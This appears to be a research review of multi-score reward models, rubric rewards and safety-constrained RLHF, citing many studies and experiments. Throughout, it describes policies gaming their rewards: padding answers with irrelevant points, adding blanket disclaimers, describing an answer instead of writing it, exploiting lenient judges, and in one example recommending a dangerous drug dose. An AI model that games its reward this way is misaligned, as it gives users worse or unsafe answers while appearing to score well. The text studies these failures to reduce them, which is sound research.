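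Benchmark accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the size of the rewards. If a correction halves the reward gap between every pair of answers, the ranking and the accuracy stay the same. But in the earlier example, where the gap made the policy about 55 times as likely to write the better answer, half the gap would make it only about 7 times as likely. Lamparth and colleagues show that subtracting a feature generally changes the spread of rewards, so the corrected reward can affect the policy more or less strongly than the developer intended.

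### Checking a verbosity correction

ArmoRM's subtraction has the same form as the length penalty in the experiment, and Lamparth and colleagues say their analysis covers both this correction and ODIN. ArmoRM wouldn't necessarily make a policy overconfident, because its correction uses a verbosity score instead of a token count and its multiples come from data. But the evidence for ArmoRM is its accuracy on RewardBench, a kind of test that can't detect this problem.

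A better check is to train one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then compare their answers. A version that needs less compute uses each reward to pick the best of several answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison can distinguish all four outcomes in the table if the developer measures true quality and every other feature that might have changed. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and repeating the test with a second starting policy.

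Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. Twelve had improved a policy's answers, but their developers hadn't measured the side effects they needed to check. Five had made answers worse in at least one setting. One of these was adaptive length-bias mitigation, which its developers had designed to avoid overcorrection.

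Aspect ratings could make these checks easier, because a developer who already has scores for several qualities can see which ones change as answers get shorter. But the ratings have to cover the relevant qualities. HelpSteer has no score for confidence, so a policy that became overconfident would show up only if its correctness score fell. The score might not fall if the labels came from ordinary annotators, since confident wording led Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers to miss errors. A correctness score trained on such labels could rise while the policy's answers became less accurate, so a developer would also need to test the policy on questions with known answers, such as those in TriviaQA.

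## What separate scores let developers and users adjust

With separate scores, a developer can change how much each quality counts without collecting new labels. They can change the weights in the reward and then train the policy, or they can train a model that accepts requested scores, so a user can ask for high correctness and low verbosity each time they use it. A reward model that returns only an overall score allows neither, although a developer can still add a penalty for something a program can measure, such as length.

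### Changing the weights before training

Wu and colleagues tried three weights for relevance and kept the weights for factual accuracy (0.5) and completeness (0.3) fixed. They trained a policy for each setting and scored its answers with the same reward models they had used in training:

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
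| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

The relevance and accuracy columns give the share of sentence parts or sentences in which the reward model detected no fault. The completeness column gives an average reward, which has no fixed scale.

The reward calculation shows why these qualities compete. Each part of a sentence earns +1 if it is relevant and −1 if it is not, and each whole sentence earns +1 if it is accurate and −1 if it is not. Suppose the policy answers the question about atmospheric gases and adds "The atmosphere is a layer of gases, which gravity holds in place." The sentence is true, but the relevance model scores both halves as irrelevant. Leaving completeness aside, an accuracy weight of 0.5 and a relevance weight of $w$ give the sentence a reward of $0.5 - 2w$. This is −0.3 at the highest relevance weight, −0.1 at the middle one and +0.1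 at the lowest, so the policy gains from adding the sentence only at the lowest weight.

Background sentences also raise the accuracy figure, because the policy can copy them from the passages it receives with the question. More than 80 percent of the factual errors that people marked were in direct answers, where the model had to pick out the right fact. Completeness also conflicts with relevance. During training, relevance rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose.

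Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time:

| Reward models used | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factual accuracy | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

The policy copied long stretches of the passages without the relevance model, and it answered directly but made up many of its facts without the accuracy model. Removing the relevance model lowered accuracy, even though reducing its weight from 0.3 to 0.2 had raised accuracy. A developer therefore can't safely predict the effect of a large weight change from the effect of a small one.

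These figures come from the same reward models that the policy was trained to score well on, so they may overstate the real changes. When the researchers read 30 sets of answers, 24 followed the expected pattern. Each setting also needs its own training run, so three groups of users with different tastes would need three policies.

### Asking for scores when the model answers

SteerLM, which Nvidia researchers introduced in 2023, trains one model that can respond to many different requests. For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues applied it as follows:

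1. They trained a scoring model on human ratings. It predicted HelpSteer's five scores and four others, including humour and toxicity, from a volunteer-made dataset called Open Assistant.
2. They used the scoring model to label the answers in Open Assistant.
3. They fine-tuned a language model to write each answer when given the prompt and that answer's scores.

The original method has an optional fourth step, which samples new answers from the model and trains the model on them. Wang and colleagues left this step out because it brought little improvement.

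SteerLM doesn't need reinforcement learning or a rule for combining scores, and it can learn from bad answers as well as good ones. In the gas example, the model would learn to write the short answer when asked for correctness 4 and verbosity 0, and the long answer with the error when asked for correctness 2 and verbosity 3. A user could then ask for correctness 4 and verbosity 3, a combination that neither answer had.

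Raising the requested verbosity increased the average answer length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity increased the reading level only slightly, from 8.5 to 9.1 US school grades. The reading-level formula uses only sentence length and syllables per word, so it may have missed a change in depth. When asked what gravity is, the model described a force that pulls things together at low complexity and mentioned the curvature of spacetime at high complexity. Wang and colleagues didn't report whether changing one requested score also affected the other qualities.

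The original training also doesn't check that an answer has the scores requested. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues describe SteerLM 2.0, which tries to correct this. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and requested scores $a$, Bayes' rule gives the ideal model:

$$P(y\mid a,x)\propto P(y\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,y)$$

Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two answers when nobody requests scores. If the scoring model gives the first a 60 percent chance of having the requested scores and the second a 20 percent chance, the ideal model would write the first three times as often as the second. SteerLM 2.0 samples several answers from the original model and trains a new model to approximate these proportions.

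### What each label contributed

Wang and colleagues retrained the HelpSteer model without each label in turn. They measured general quality with MT-Bench and factual accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions:

| Label left out | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 8.7 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 8.6 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 9.0 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 8.3 |
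| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 8.0 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 8.3 |

Every label improved the MT-Bench score. Leaving out helpfulness raised the TruthfulQA score, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that training for helpfulness alone can reduce accuracy somewhat. But the rise was only 0.014, and other results make it less clear what each label controls. Leaving out verbosity lowered TruthfulQA by 0.040, nearly three times as much as leaving out correctness did. Leaving out correctness alone lowered MT-Bench about as much as leaving out all five labels (a score of 6.90), so the labels' separate effects aren't additive.

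Complexity behaved more as its name suggests, since removing it lowered the reading grade more than removing any other label did. A label that mostly repeats another gives the user little extra control, and complexity overlaps with helpfulness much less than correctness does.

### Why safety is the clearest case for separation

Helpfulness and safety are less closely related than helpfulness and correctness. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of safety labels, reports no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness reward and whether people had labelled it safe. Helpfulness and safety also conflict when someone asks for help with something dangerous.

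*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained separate reward models for the two qualities. Annotators compared answers under one set of guidelines for helpfulness and another for safety, and Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in total. The reward for an answer combined the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$, both between 0 and 1:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s<0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

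On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 percent of all unsafe answers. The safety tags gave some further protection because the safety score always applied on tagged prompts.

A threshold can handle cases like the blocked drain, where no fixed weights work, but this one can still favor a dangerous answer. Suppose that on an untagged prompt, a dangerous answer has a safety score of 0.12 and a safe but useless one has a helpfulness score of 0.05. The rule compares these scores directly even though they are on different scales, so the dangerous answer gets the higher reward.

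On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model was only slightly more accurate than the helpfulness model, at 64.5 percent against 62.8 percent. The gap was wider when annotators had found one answer significantly better, at 94.3 percent against 89.9 percent. On helpfulness comparisons, the safety model scored only 56.2 percent, against 63.2 percent for the helpfulness model. The helpfulness model was also trained on some safety data, so it was partly a combined model. Its results suggest that a separate safety score was useful mainly because Meta could write a rule that used it.

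### Setting a limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the threshold for each answer with a limit on average harm. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations. They then compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The researchers trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on the helpfulness comparisons. On the safety labels they trained a cost model, whose score $C$ rises with harm. Since comparisons set no zero point, the loss also uses the safe and unsafe labels:

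$$L_{\text{cost}}=-\log\sigma(C_1-C_2)-\log\sigma(s_1C_1)-\log\sigma(s_2C_2)$$

Here answer 1 is the more harmful of the two, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. If an unsafe answer gets a cost of 2, its label adds 0.13 to the loss, but if it gets −2, the label adds 2.13. Training pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe ones below it.

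The policy then learns to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average cost, plus a margin $d$ that the developer chooses, at or below zero. In practice it trains on the reward $R-\lambda C$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ changes during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, gives the update as

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,J_C$$

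where $J_C$ is the recent average cost plus the margin, and $\alpha$ is a step size. If $\lambda$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $J_C$ is 2, the policy is over the limit and $\lambda$ rises to 1.22. If $J_C$ is −2, the policy is within the limit and $\lambda$ falls to 0.82.

Suppose someone asks how to remove old paint. A thorough but risky answer has a helpfulness of 3 and a cost of 1, and a more cautious one has a helpfulness of 1.5 and a cost of −1:

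| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Risky answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The cautious answer scores higher overall once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.75. If the policy's answers are too harmful on average, $\lambda$ keeps rising until cautious answers score higher. When the answers are safe enough, $\lambda$ falls, so the policy can become more helpful again.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. In human evaluations, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which implies that people would prefer the new model's answers about 89 and 80 percent of the time. Most of the final round's gain was in helpfulness, as expected once the model was within the limit. Part of the improvement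 must have come from new data, because after the first round the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

The researchers also trained policies with fixed weights on the cost score, testing seven values from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those from the moving multiplier.

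They also had workers give a single overall preference for the first round's answers. Workers agreed with one another 61.65 percent of the time on these, compared with 69.00 percent when they judged helpfulness separately and 66.53 percent when they judged safety separately. A policy trained on the overall preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less. Both kinds of label covered the same answers, so this is close to a direct test of the two. But the overall version also lacked the safe and unsafe labels and the limit on harm, so the result doesn't show how much the separate judgments achieved on their own.

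A limit on the average harm score can allow rare but very harmful answers. Nine answers with a score of −1 and one with a score of 8 average −0.1, which is within the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods with stricter limits. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the policy is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The paper's own method leaves the policy unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm during generation, so a developer should be able to shift the balance without retraining.

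### When a new weight has little effect

Some training algorithms can discard part of the information in separate scores. GRPO, which is commonly used to train language models, samples several answers to each prompt and rescales their total rewards to a fixed average and spread. Suppose an answer can earn one point for being correct and one for staying within a length limit. If GRPO samples two answers that earn zero points and one point, it rescales their rewards to −0.71 and +0.71. It produces the same values if the second answer earns both points, so training encourages that answer no more strongly.

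In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rescale each reward separately before adding them, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the second answer earns both points. They found that a policy still often pursued the easier goal, whatever the weights. For example, a model can learn to write shorter answers well before it learns to solve harder mathematics problems. Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one, so that an answer earns its point for length only if it is also correct, worked better than raising the hard one's weight. With this rule, smaller changes in the weights had more of their intended effect.

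*Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) suggests this happens because, after separate rescaling, a reward affects training only on prompts where the sampled answers differ on it. If they differ on length for 80 percent of prompts and on correctness for 20 percent, length provides four times as much signal at equal weights. The paper's method uses these percentages to reset the weights for each batch. The problem is probably worst for pass-or-fail rewards, since graded scores, such as correctness from 0 to 4, would differ at least slightly on most prompts.

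Setting weights automatically doesn't settle which qualities should matter more. *SAW* (2026) reviews several methods that adjust the balance during training, some of which seek a policy that can't improve on one goal without losing on another. Both a very cautious policy and a very blunt one could meet that condition, so someone still has to choose between them. Meta chose 0.15 as its safety threshold, and a developer using Safe RLHF has to choose the margin. SteerLM lets users make some of these choices, but HelpSteer's version also accepts a toxicity score, which a developer would presumably want to fix at zero.

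### Side effects of steering

Users can also ask for a shorter or simpler answer, so requested scores are useful only if they do something that plain instructions can't. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured how well instructions work. They asked models to rewrite texts with changes in reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary or length, and used formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on each quality.

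Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants to raise difficulty to 0.6 without changing formality. If the model returns a text that scores 0.5 on both, it has made two thirds of the requested change in difficulty, but it has also raised formality by the same amount. Chang and colleagues measure side effects by dividing the unwanted movement by the total movement, which here gives $0.2/\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.71$. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the best models on this measure, had a median of 0.718.

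When models made a text harder to read, they tended to make it more formal too. Llama-3.3-70B's median distance from the target was 0.404 when users asked for both changes in the same direction, and 0.535 when they asked for harder but less formal text, or the reverse. More detailed prompts, including ones that told the model to change nothing else, didn't solve the problem. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

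Reinforcement learning helped more. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to reduce its distance from the requested difficulty and formality cut the average distance from 0.300 to 0.119. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, partly because the original model had returned 13 percent of texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects. Training also removed the gap in side effects between requests that followed the usual correlation and requests that went against it, but mainly because side effects for the first kind rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while those for the second barely changed, from 0.330 to 0.317. A single overall score would not have shown these changes separately.

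Related qualities also interfere inside the model. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) studies steering a model by adding a direction to its internal activity for each quality. In a small Llama model, the directions for "concise" and "expert" partly opposed each other, with a cosine of −0.45, while those for "casual" and "empathetic" overlapped, with a cosine of 0.46. If a developer adds two directions of length 1, the push towards each quality is 1 plus the cosine. Concise and expert would each get 0.55 times the intended push, and casual and empathetic would each get 1.46 times. Its method reduces this interference by steering all the qualities together, and it produced more balanced results than simply adding the directions.

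### Scores against plain instructions

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of request more directly in *Steerable by Design*. They fine-tuned the same 2.8-billion-parameter model twice on the same conversations. One version received a plain instruction to express a concept, and the other received a SteerLM-style list of features with a level for each. An AI judge scored how strongly the answers expressed 100 concepts, and the version with plain instructions scored higher.

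Castillo and colleagues note that their setup favoured the instructions. The features also came from a language model's internal activity rather than human ratings, so a list of them could only approximate a concept that an instruction could name. Numbers might work better than instructions for a quality that varies by degree, such as verbosity, because an instruction like "slightly shorter" is vague.

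SteerLM also did worse in an earlier comparison. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that a model trained to respond to written feedback stayed close to the model it started from, while a version of SteerLM drifted so far that its text had a very low probability under the starting model. That version differed from the original SteerLM in both its feedback and its training, so the drift may not be typical. A better test would ask both kinds of model for the same change in verbosity or complexity, then measure how accurately they made it and what else changed.

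## How scores built from many criteria hold up during training

Benchmark accuracy doesn't show how well a reward holds up once a policy trains against it. Since 2025, much of the research on this problem has used rubric rewards, which replace a short list of aspects with criteria written for each prompt. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that a single overall score is easy to game because it compresses too much, and that explicit criteria leave fewer loopholes. Training experiments only partly support these claims.

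### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, using a reference answer as a guide. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training, another model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. If $c_k$ is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

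$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

One of the medical questions describes a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Suppose one answer works through the formula and recommends the full 780, while another recommends 150 and explains the risk but shows no working:

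| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with working | Safe dose, no working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | half met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | met | not met |
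| Interprets the severity of the test result | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | not met | met |
| Reward | | 0.38 or 0.51 | 0.49 |

A strict judge gives the full-dose answer 0.38 because the answer never adjusts the dose. A lenient judge credits the half-met criterion and gives the answer 0.51, and the policy then learns to recommend the dangerous dose. The lenient judge's error matters so much because the other criteria had already made up for most of the points the answer lost on the dose.

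### Separate verdicts or one score

Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and give the answer a single score from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from Alibaba, with each kind of reward, and the single score gave the best results overall. They describe the weighted sum as easier to interpret but potentially brittle. With the single score, the judge gave an overall rating and used the rubric as a list of aspects to consider, much like the notes that helped Skywork's annotators make better comparisons.

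Training on the single score also beat training with a judge that had no rubric, by up to 31 percent on HealthBench (an OpenAI test that uses health conversations and criteria written by physicians) and 7 percent on a multiple-choice science test. The reference answers may account for much of this gain. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, a policy trained with an unaided judge scored 23.9. The score rose to 31.7 when the judge had the reference answer, and to 35.9 when it had a rubric written from the reference answer. With a rubric written without the reference answer, the score was 32.0. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main HealthBench evaluation, so some of the 31 percent could also come from the policy learning to write answers that this particular judge scores highly.

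*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives stronger evidence about how to combine verdicts, because it keeps the wording of the medical criteria fixed. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B and used a different judge to grade the results in two ways. Coverage measures how many of HealthBench's detailed criteria an answer meets, while appropriateness uses a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly:

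| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of separate verdicts, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Related criteria grouped, with credit only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When a reward sums the scores for each criterion, an easy criterion can earn as much as a hard one. The researchers edited the original model's answers and found that naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the summed reward replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, including one that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

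Answers that were 42 percent shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. Changing the rule for combining scores recovered less than 40 percent of the loss, and every policy in the table ended well below the original model on appropriateness. The effect also depends on the task, since the equivalent score for writing tasks rose by 16 points with the same kind of summed reward.

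### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares a similar method with ordinary reward models. For each instruction, a 72-billion-parameter model used several answers of varying quality to list the ways an answer could fail, then turned these into yes-or-no questions. The same model scored two new answers on each question from 0 to 100, averaging 25 attempts. For questions that code can settle, such as whether a text contains a certain word, a small program also checked the answer.

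The researchers used the weighted totals to pick the better answer in each pair and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the results with DPO. They repeated the training with pairs chosen by ArmoRM, by an earlier Skywork reward model, and by the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. FollowBench and InFoBench test whether answers satisfy explicit requirements, while the other two tests use overall comparisons:

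| Source of labels | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Only checklists improved on the starting model in every column. They also beat the unaided judge everywhere, which is good evidence that the questions themselves helped. The title's broader claim is harder to support, because each method did best on the kind of evaluation it resembled. Checklists did better where the test was a list of requirements, and Skywork did better on both tests of overall quality.

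The checklist scores were less accurate than either reward model on most of RewardBench, with 71.4 percent on safety against 90.5 for ArmoRM. Again, benchmark accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the trained policy. Scoring the data took about four days on eight high-end GPUs.

Even in this setting, the policy sometimes gamed the scoring in early experiments by describing the answer it was supposed to write instead of writing it. In response, Viswanathan and colleagues added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and suit its context. Their policy also learned from pairs sampled and labelled before training began, so it had fewer chances to find weaknesses in the scoring than a policy that keeps writing new answers for the judge.

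### Gaming the judge and gaming the rubric

A policy can raise its rubric score without giving better answers if the judge credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained policies on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

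On medical questions, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weaker judge but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger one. The most common mistake was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, as in the bicarbonate example.

Training with a stronger judge did not make up for the gaps in the rubric. When the three models compared answers using the medical rubrics, they chose the policy trained with the stronger judge on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubrics, they chose the original model on 78.4 percent. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

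About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 percent rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that the answer should advise seeing a healthcare provider, which a policy can satisfy by adding the same disclaimer to every reply. Such a criterion is much easier to write than a list of all the ways an answer can be misleading or padded.

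This explanation fits the results, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by changing the balance of criteria. The evidence against the trained policy also comes largely from overall comparisons by AI judges, which are biased. They usually favour longer answers, but here they preferred the shorter ones. The researchers also counted individual claims and found that false ones increased during training.

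One response is to repair weak criteria before training starts, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) keeps the criteria unchanged but ignores a random 30 to 50 percent of them at each training step, so that no single criterion earns a reward every time. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. The method is weaker when criteria overlap, because if two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, both are removed only 25 percent of the time. A second version of the method therefore drops similar criteria together.

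The researchers trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tracked progress with a stronger judge. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5 and averaged 50.4 over the last third of training. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8 and averaged 57.4, so dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the full-rubric run near its peak would have produced a better policy than continuing to train with dropout. However, developers need the stronger judge to find that peak, and it costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

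### When one quality falls as the total rises

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) looked at which parts of the rubric score rise and fall during training. They trained Qwen3-4B on ordinary chat prompts and sorted the criteria into five dimensions: instruction-following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total score kept rising, but the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose at first and then fell.

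The score for communication style stalled. Because the dimensions overlap, the researchers also used a statistical method to remove the overlap, and the remaining scores for style and factual reliability fell. To check that this wasn't an artefact of the method, they looked separately at the criteria about conciseness, which made up a third of the weight for style, and the score on these also fell steadily. The policy had learned to list redundant or irrelevant points, which satisfied more of the other criteria.

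The total is a weighted average of the dimension scores, and each dimension's weight depends on how many criteria it has and how important they are. The dimensions that improved had much more weight than those that stalled or declined. Nobody chose this balance. If a rubric has nine criteria about content and one about conciseness, a policy gains more by meeting two extra content criteria than it loses by rambling.

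The remedy rescales the sampled answers' scores on each rubric dimension separately, as GDPO does, so that they have the same average and spread on every dimension. It then averages each answer's rescaled scores with equal weights and rescales those averages again.

Suppose the policy writes three answers, and the rubric has nine content criteria and one on conciseness, all with the same weight:

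| | Long answer | Concise answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content criteria met | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Conciseness criterion met | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Share of all criteria met | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Training signal from that share | +0.80 | +0.32 | −1.12 |
| Content, rescaled | +1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Conciseness, rescaled | −0.58 | +1.15 | −0.58 |
| Training signal after balancing | +0.30 | +0.82 | −1.12 |

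The ordinary reward encourages the long answer most, while the balanced one encourages the concise answer most. Rescaling before averaging is essential. Here content scores range from 0.56 to 1 while conciseness is either 0 or 1, so a plain average of the two would let the single conciseness criterion dominate. Xia and colleagues tested this simpler method, and it did worse than leaving the imbalance alone:

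| Reward | Best Arena-Hard score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Weighted share of criteria met | 70.8 | 67.4 |
| Same, with half the criteria dropped at random | 72.7 | 69.5 |
| Dimensions averaged without rescaling | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Dimensions rescaled, then averaged | 74.3 | 72.5 |

The total rubric score rose about as fast with balancing as without it, so the method doesn't work just by slowing training. On a science test with known answers, it raised the average score late in training from 40.7 to 49.7. On medical questions, where the rubrics spread their weight more evenly, it did about as well as dropout (55.7 against 55.5).

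Balancing also made answers 12 percent shorter at step 400 and 13 percent shorter at step 600, but it barely slowed their growth. Between those steps, answers grew by 37 percent with balancing and 38 percent without it.

Weighting each quality equally is also a choice, and it may not be what users want, because one vague criterion about tone can then count as much as nine precise ones about content combined. Equal weighting can't protect a quality that has no criteria, so it doesn't rule out reward bias substitution through features such as flattery.

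### Comparing answers one criterion at a time

All these methods score each answer separately. Motwani and colleagues, who argued that overall verdicts dilute the signal about each criterion, built a training method that compares answers instead. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion, such as plot. An answer's reward on that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. When all the answers would get the same high score, absolute scores give the policy nothing to learn from, but comparisons still separate the answers.

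Training starts with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. The researchers chose 100 steps after training models on one criterion at a time. The models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then fell. A policy can therefore overdo even a sensible criterion that a judge assesses by comparison.

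Motwani and colleagues tested the method on short fiction and on HealthBench, again with Qwen3-4B. The fiction test, FictionBench, reports how often GPT-5.2 prefers the trained model's stories to the original model's:

| Use of the criteria | FictionBench win rate | HealthBench improvement |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| All at once, comparisons | 69.6% | not given |
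| Added gradually, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Added gradually, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

For fiction, nearly all the gain came from having the judge compare stories instead of giving absolute scores. Comparing added 12.1 points when the judge used all the criteria from the start and 18.2 when the criteria were added gradually. Adding criteria gradually raised the result by 4.3 points with comparisons and slightly lowered it with absolute scores. Each FictionBench evaluation uses only 40 pairs of stories, so a difference of 4 points could easily be chance. However, three runs that added the criteria in random orders scored between 73.9 and 81.0, all above the 69.6 for comparisons that used every criterion from the start, which suggests that adding criteria gradually does help.

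On HealthBench the pattern was reversed, with most of the improvement coming from adding criteria gradually and only 1.2 points more from comparing responses. The researchers think this is because medical criteria are easier to check, so absolute scores are already fairly reliable, while a plot is hard to judge on its own.

Three professional annotators also preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time, so the gains on fiction don't come only from pleasing AI judges. The main drawback is the number of judgments required, since eight answers form 28 pairs and comparing each pair on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons per prompt.

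### Rubrics and overall preferences under equal training

Policies can also game reward models trained on overall comparisons. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that when a policy is trained against a learned reward model, true quality rises, peaks and then declines while the reward keeps climbing. Yang and colleagues note that their own curves follow this pattern. Bai and colleagues saw an early sign of it when their two reward models began to disagree about the policy's answers. Evidence that policies game rubrics therefore doesn't show that overall comparisons are safer. Testing that would require training the same policy in the same way on each reward.

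Viswanathan and colleagues did this for a single round of DPO, with mixed results. The more direct test comes from Xia and colleagues, who replaced the rubric score with the reward from Skywork's Llama model and kept the policy and the benchmark the same. They also tried several ways of using both:

| Reward | Best Arena-Hard score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 70.8 | 67.4 |
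| Preference reward alone | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Sum of the two | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Preference reward as one more balanced dimension | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Only the part of the preference reward that the rubric doesn't explain | 81.2 | 79.6 |

The preference reward beat the rubric by almost 10 points. It also fell less from its peak, with a late average 1 point below it, compared with 3.4 points for the rubric. This is the clearest evidence that a good model of overall preferences can be harder to game than a rubric, at least over 600 steps of training.

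The result has important limits. Skywork's model learned from 26 million comparisons, while a small general-purpose model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored answers against the rubrics, so the two rewards differed in more than their format. Arena-Hard also relies on overall comparisons, which suits a reward trained on them. The experiment covered only chat, because good preference models for medicine and science weren't readily available. The researchers reported answer lengths only for the two policies trained on rubrics, so it's unclear whether the preference-trained policy won partly by writing more.

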